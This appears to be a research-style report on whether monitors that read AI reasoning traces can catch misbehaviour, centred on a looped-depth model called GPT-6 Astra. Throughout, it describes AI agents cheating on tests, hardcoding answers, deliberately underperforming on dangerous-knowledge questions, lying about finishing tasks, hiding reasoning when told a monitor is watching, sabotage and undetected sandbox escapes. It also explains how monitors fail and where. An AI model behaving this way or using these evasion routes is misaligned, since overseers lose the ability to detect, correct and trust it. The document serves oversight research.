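In the earlier grid of 3 layers and 5 positions, where the user supplied all the tokens, the longest path had three steps. A second pass through the layers raises this to six, because the first layer in the second pass can use results from the third layer in the first pass, at its own position and every earlier one, without the model writing a token in between.

A second pass through the same layers should help most with chains of facts. Suppose a model stores the facts it needs in its lower layers and only identifies an inventor in its upper ones. In a standard transformer, the lower layers have already run by then, so to look up a fact about the inventor, the model needs a second copy of that fact higher up, or it has to write the name. With a second pass, the lower layers can look up that fact.

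The claim that Astra uses this design comes from a report in *The Information*, which cited an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. According to Hashim, Greenblatt responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki made the comparison with GPT-4 in reply to the same news, without denying that Astra uses recurrence.

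A depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's is fairly reassuring about Astra itself. In the earlier 61-layer example, doubling the depth would raise the steps per forward pass from 61 to 122, while a trace of 650 tokens already allows about 40,000, so long dependent calculations would still have to go through the text. Hashim reports that some safety researchers object to the precedent because they think no company should give up any monitorability for performance. The precedent also matters in practice, because a developer that has learned to train looped models can increase R without adding any weights, so further depth takes fewer resources than it would in an ordinary transformer.

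Pachocki also doesn't say in his statement how OpenAI counts depth. Sheffield and colleagues developed their measure of opaque serial depth to support another proposal, that AI companies disclose how much reasoning their architectures allow outside the text.

A doubling of depth would fit Subramani's estimate that Astra can follow roughly twice as many hops of recalled facts as its predecessor. But depth can't explain the whole trend. No-CoT scores had been rising for years in models with no reported loops, and Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models had grown only slowly. Most of the earlier progress must have come from models making better use of a similar number of steps.

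### What Astra still can't do silently

*Think Fast* reports that Astra improved most on tasks that seem to need serial reasoning. The table gives the share of problems each model solved without writing out its reasoning.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to 10 lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring a rule from coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
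| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grids) | 1% | 55% |
| Puzzle Baron (logic puzzles) | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Hash (a scrambling calculation) | 4% | 20% |
| KenKen (number grids with sums) | 3% | 15% |

The perfect score on lookups seems to conflict with Subramani's limit of four or five hops. The difference is probably that the lookup prompt contains the links, so the model doesn't have to recall them and can join them in parallel. If A leads to B and B leads to C, one position can record that A leads to C while other positions join other pairs of links. Ten links become five, then three, then two, then one, so the model needs four rounds instead of ten. It can't do this with a chain of recalled facts, because it can't look up the second fact until it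 has the first.

Sudoku and KenKen are harder to shorten in this way. Filling one cell changes what can go in the others, and a solver often has to try a number, follow the consequences and go back. Astra had even odds of solving Sudoku puzzles that take a person about 1.5 minutes and KenKen puzzles that take about 15 seconds. For crosswords the figure was 28 seconds, but the obstacle there may be different, since models read tokens and have trouble with individual letters. A low score therefore shows that Astra can't do the task without a written trace, but it doesn't show that a lack of depth is the reason. To test that, researchers would need to compare scores with and without a trace on problems of known serial length.

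At the other end, Astra's horizon was 2.6 hours on a task that involves monitoring an agent's actions. People probably take that long because there is a lot to read, whereas a transformer processes a whole text in parallel. Human time depends on both the amount of material and the number of dependent steps, but only the steps force a model to write. Astra's median horizon is about 4 minutes across the 16 benchmarks where the team could fit a usable curve. This is far below the pooled estimate, but it leaves out the tasks that Astra had already mastered.

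A horizon of half an hour refers to how long a person would take, not how long the model thinks. Astra does all its silent work on an answer in one forward pass, and the serial limit applies however long a person would take. Repeating the pass doesn't by itself lengthen the silent chain, because only the written token leads back to the bottom layer. This weakens the argument of one commenter on the Astra estimate, who reasoned that even 4 minutes of planning would give a person ample time to consider escaping and to look for harmless-looking first steps, and that the model could repeat this any number of times. A plan that the model can form in a few steps may still never appear in the trace. If each move depends on working out the consequences of the last, the model's results on KenKen are probably a better guide to what it can plan silently than its results on competition maths.

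## What a monitor that reads the trace can and cannot catch

Much of the case for reading traces assumes that models have to write down their reasoning when they do something dangerous, so it matters for oversight how much work they can do silently. Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a trace to expose misbehaviour. On hard tasks, a model can't finish without reasoning in text, which they call the necessity to think out loud. On easier tasks, it often reasons in text anyway, which they call the propensity to think out loud.

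### What the argument assumes

The necessity argument holds only if long chains of dependent steps must pass through written tokens, the most serious misbehaviour requires such chains, and a reader can understand the tokens. In support of the second condition, Korbak and colleagues point out that the models of 2025 probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack or copy their own weights to another computer unnoticed. Doing either would probably take a lot of planning, especially if the model also had to avoid detection.

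Early decisions are consistent with the claim about long chains. If a probe can read a choice at the end of the prompt, the model made it in a single forward pass and didn't need a long chain. To catch choices like this, a monitor has to rely on the model's tendency to write its reasoning down anyway. Silent computation, whether over filler tokens or in a looped model, makes it less likely that serious misbehaviour requires a written chain. Without a trace, models can now solve some problems that would take a person perhaps half an hour, so fewer harmful tasks are hard enough to require one.

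The hint experiments are a problem for the claim that readers can understand the trace, because every sentence may make sense while the trace omits the cause of the conclusion. By contrast, in problems such as parity, the answer settles only at the last written step, as the necessity argument predicts.

Even when a hard task requires a model to write out its work, the model doesn't have to write out its motive. To steal data, a model may have to write out how a database is organised, but it doesn't have to write that the purpose is theft. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a trace could contain only the harmless-looking part of the reasoning.

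They also say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters because necessity weakens as models get better at reasoning without writing it down, while a change in training could remove the propensity much faster. For example, a penalty on long traces might teach a model to leave out steps that a monitor needs.

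For agents, the necessity argument applies to tool calls as well as the trace. An agent writes a tool call as tokens and gets the result back as more tokens, so it can use tool calls to extend its chain of serial steps. The architecture therefore guarantees only that a long chain passes through the trace or the actions, and a monitor that reads just one of them may miss part of the chain.

### Three ways to cheat on a test

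Agents do cheat on tests. AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert.

Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that passes a single test. The test expects the number 42, and the agent writes code that always returns 42. It can choose to do this as soon as it has read the prompt, without working anything out.

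In another case, the agent doesn't know how the tests work. To cheat, it has to find out through a series of experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last.

In a third case, the user wants a function that gives the largest number of regions you can make in a circle by joining *n* points on it with straight lines. The tests cover one to five points, where the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The agent notices that the answers double and writes a function that continues the doubling, although it knows that the answer for six points is 31, not 32. It could do all of this reasoning without writing any of it in the trace.

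| | Reader of the trace | Reader of the actions | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always return 42 | May see "I'll just return 42", or nothing about it | Sees 42 in the code | May find a leaning towards cheating before the trace starts |
| Plan with many dependent steps | Sees much of the plan, though perhaps not its purpose | Sees a series of actions that may each look ordinary | Probably finds no finished plan at the prompt, only partial results as the model reaches them |
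| Doubling formula | May see only ordinary remarks about the code | Sees code that looks like an honest attempt | May find "31" or a concept such as "wrong" |

A decision made early can still be visible in the trace. The agent that returns 42 may have made its choice before writing anything and still state it in its first sentence. Even if it doesn't, the cheating is obvious from the code, so a monitor that reads the agent's actions can catch it without the trace.

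The doubling formula is harder to catch because an honest programmer could make the same mistake. It counts as cheating only because the agent has identified the formula as wrong, and neither the trace nor the code has to show this. A probe could help, but finding "31" in the hidden states would show only that the model had computed the right value, not that it had decided to ignore it.

When the plan has many steps, the trace is the most useful thing to read, because the results of the agent's experiments aren't yet available at the prompt. The decision to cheat may still come early, and a probe might detect it.

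### How much early decisions cost a monitor

We can estimate the cost of early decisions with some invented numbers. Suppose 40% of an agent's bad decisions are early and the trace states half of these, whereas it states 95% of the late ones. A perfect reader, meaning one that catches every bad decision the trace states, would catch

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77

or 77% of the total. If 80% of the decisions are early, this falls to 59%. The table shows what happens when the agent states more or fewer of its early decisions.

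| Share of bad decisions that are early | 25% of early ones stated | 50% stated | 80% stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% caught | 77% caught | 89% caught |
| 80% | 39% caught | 59% caught | 83% caught |

If the agent states 80% of its early decisions, doubling the number of early decisions lowers the monitor's catch rate by only 6 percentage points. If it states 25%, the same change lowers the rate by 28 points. How often a model states its early decisions can therefore matter more than how many it makes. The experiments on early decisions mostly used quiz questions, simple tool calls and refusals, and none measured either number for real misbehaviour.

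A real monitor would also miss some of the decisions stated in the trace. If it detected 90% of them, the 77% would fall to 69%.

### Evidence that traces help

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used traces to detect it during training. Korbak and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models often state such intentions openly, with phrases like "Let's hack", and that monitors that read traces can catch more than those that read only actions. They also cite its warning that training a model on the content of its trace may make the trace a worse guide to its decisions.

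In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR argued that traces can be useful for monitoring despite the results of hint tests. METR asked whether traces contain enough information for monitoring, a lower standard than containing everything behind a decision. It found that traces were informative as long as the model's reasoning was too complex for a single forward pass, which fits the necessity argument.

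Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), take the same view of faithfulness and add that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. A faithful trace in French is unmonitorable if the monitor can't read French. An incomplete trace may still contain the one sentence a monitor needs.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes their suite as 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. The evaluations come in three types:

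- Some change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a patient's own guess to a set of medical notes, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.
- Some use maths and physics problems with only a few possible solutions. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of these, and the monitor has to find signs of it.
- Some have an outcome that proves what the model did. For example, a coding task may require a speed that no program can reach, so if the tests pass, the model must have cheated.

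The suite's score, like that of Ivanova and colleagues, is accuracy on positive cases multiplied by accuracy on negative ones. A monitor that read only the trace did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers, and a monitor that read everything generally did best. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one.

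The result most relevant to early decisions comes from Flaky-tools, a set of tasks in which tools fail or vital information is missing. The model misbehaves if it claims to have finished the task or hides that it couldn't. In their other tests with a provable outcome, Guan and colleagues found that the only cases the monitor seemed to miss were probably mislabelled, but in Flaky-tools they found misbehaviour that the trace didn't reveal. They suggest this is because lying about having finished a task takes no reasoning. The result supports the distinction between necessity and propensity, and shows that the misbehaviour a trace doesn't reveal can include plain dishonesty.

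A monitor can score high on this suite and still raise more false alarms than correct ones if bad runs are rare. Suppose it flags 99% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, which gives a score of 0.98. If one run in a thousand is bad, 100,000 runs produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Korbak and colleagues note that false alarms may be tolerable if the response takes little effort, such as having the model try again, but people couldn't investigate each one in a large deployment.

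The scoring is also lenient when a test changes the prompt. In an invented example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks one of four options at random without a hint, so it picks the hinted option 25% of the time, and this rises to 85% with the hint. The hint must be responsible for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the hinted answers, and a monitor gets full marks for detection if it flags that many. But the model deliberately follows the hint 80% of the time, which accounts for 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor with full marks could therefore miss a quarter of the answers in which the model deliberately followed the hint. The researchers chose the lower figure because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused in a real test.

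### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that, on the same kind of tests, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most trace lengths. A monitor that read both the trace and the actions also did worse. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words and less tendency to do so, which weakens both of the reasons Korbak and colleagues gave.

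When Astra did write at length, most, but not all, of the gap disappeared. In the test with medical notes, the patient's guess shifted Astra's diagnoses, but the trace contained what looked like an independent reason for them. This resembles the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues found with hints. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's guess more often than Sol's did, so some of the information missing from the trace was available in the answer.

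Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but OpenAI examined the individual tests and found that some of the improvement came from the monitor's errors on Sol. In another test, the monitor did better on Astra because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done, though it tried just as hard.

OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions about the content or style of their traces. When traces were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, a user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about something else. Astra's trace described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, and it answered correctly. It must have recalled the name without writing it in the trace, as we would expect for a single fact.

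In other tests, OpenAI told the models to misbehave and usually also to avoid detection. It hid these instructions from the monitors. The table gives the results for Astra.

| What Astra had to do | Monitor that reads the trace | Monitor that reads the trace and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Get dangerous-knowledge questions wrong on purpose | Catches under 11% | Catches almost none |
| Write bad code on purpose | Catches none | Catches 2% |
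| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems | Misses many cases, especially when Astra reasons little | Catches nearly all |
| Break out of a restricted environment | Misses many cases when Astra reasons little | Catches all |
| Solve hard maths problems during a coding job | – | Catches all |

For deliberate underperformance, the monitor in the last column was the first stage of OpenAI's general monitoring system, while the other tasks had monitors designed for them. This probably explains some of the contrast. A more basic difference is that a wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, and a capable model needs no extra reasoning to give one. As with the doubling formula, only the model's knowledge separates cheating from error. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose.

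On the same dangerous-knowledge questions, the trace monitor caught Sol nearly every time. Sol also didn't need to write down that it was choosing wrong answers, but it wrote this down even when told to avoid detection. The drop in detection from nearly 100% to under 11% therefore mainly reflects a loss of the tendency to write such choices down.

The maths result is the best recent evidence that a model must write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't solve them without written reasoning. Astra solved them, but the monitor always detected the maths in its trace. The test favoured the monitor, which was looking for unrelated maths that stands out in a coding job. Reasoning about code for a harmful purpose would look much more like the assigned work.

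Astra's behaviour also changed when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its trace, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything. In a test where Astra had to attack a planted target, the trace monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When the prompt did mention it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught far fewer successful attacks. Some runs contained only tool calls and no trace. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack.

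In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that these results come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol in OpenAI's other tests. The results therefore show what Astra can do when asked, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would do this unprompted. But OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra's ability to underperform undetected makes other tests less trustworthy.

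### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published the findings alongside its own test results. Astra followed instructions about its trace in 93% of AISI's samples, compared with 48% for Sol, though it did much worse over long stretches of reasoning. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw traces, but they were more compressed than those of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

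People outside OpenAI usually see only a summary of the trace. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing, so an outside monitor would have little to read except the actions. AISI didn't have time to test Astra as an agent and makes no claim about whether the model can evade monitors in practice.

AISI's December 2026 report covers more models. According to 凤凰网科技, it found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

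In another experiment, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for models AISI had tested before. The figure for its newest model, code-named Derwent, was 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

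The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't measure the risk from the public model.

The experiment shows that reading actions is an unreliable substitute for reading traces. Astra's actions revealed more than Sol's in OpenAI's tests, while Mythos 5.2's revealed less than those of earlier models in AISI's tests. The experiment can't show that traces are becoming less informative, because the monitor never saw one. The simpler explanation for the high detection rate for complex escapes is that longer sequences of actions give a monitor more chances to notice something, although the rate is also similar to what the necessity argument predicts for traces.

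### Preserving traces, reading hidden states, doubting the tests

Some researchers think the priority is to keep traces readable. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, as saying that trace monitoring "has no good substitute now". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wants companies to agree on shared limits so that they don't compete by giving up monitorability. Winter argues from a legal perspective in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that making AI systems more capable must not make them harder to scrutinise.

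Developers can already trade some performance for monitorability. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can nearly match a larger model reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation and small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also made monitoring easier. Most of that benefit came from the new traces the model wrote while answering, rather than from the answers themselves.

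Follow-up questions might reveal some early decisions, because the model still has access to the hidden states it computed over the original prompt. But this works only if the model writes about what it did, and Astra's results suggest that this is becoming less likely. In one test, OpenAI could prompt Astra to be less monitorable but not more monitorable.

Preserving traces may also have drawbacks. Korbak and colleagues think that training a model's reasoning directly could make models substantially safer, even if the traces became somewhat less informative. A firm commitment never to train the reasoning directly would rule this out.

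Others want to add monitors that read hidden states. In 2025, OpenAI described such methods as a complement to trace monitoring, and after testing Astra it said developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their traces. OpenAI is looking into these monitors but has not shown that they can replace what Astra's trace no longer provides.

The evidence on early decisions suggests that a probe would add most for choices that need no working out and leave nothing suspicious in the actions, such as deliberately failing a test. Training examples are also hardest to collect for these cases, because nobody can label a wrong answer as deliberate without knowing what the model intended. Researchers can instruct a model to fail on purpose, but a probe trained on such runs might detect the instruction and miss a model that chose to fail without being told to. This is a practical concern because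 Ivanova and colleagues found that probes often did much worse on new kinds of data.

A third group doubts that current evaluations provide enough evidence to decide between these approaches. Taylor, who led AISI's December report, wrote in a personal capacity earlier in 2026 that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, but that we may be "playing on easy-mode today". AISI had just published a report on how oversight could get worse, based on 25 interviews with experts. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises that report. After Astra's release, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was too early to know whether later models would show the same pattern.

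OpenAI acknowledges that the tests in its suite may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that better-behaved models give researchers fewer examples of misbehaviour to detect. Guan and colleagues also used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have made OpenAI's traces look easier to read than those of other companies.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model not to mention three topics in its trace, including reward hacking, and monitorability fell in only one of the 13 evaluations. They find this somewhat reassuring because the damage didn't spread. But a suite without that one evaluation would not have detected the problem.

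Korbak and colleagues' more basic objection is that tests of faithfulness don't distinguish what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. Researchers could fix this by first checking whether the model can do the same task without a trace. If it can, a clean trace is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. OpenAI did this in its maths test, which used only problems that Astra needed a trace to solve, but not in its tests of deliberate failure and sabotage.
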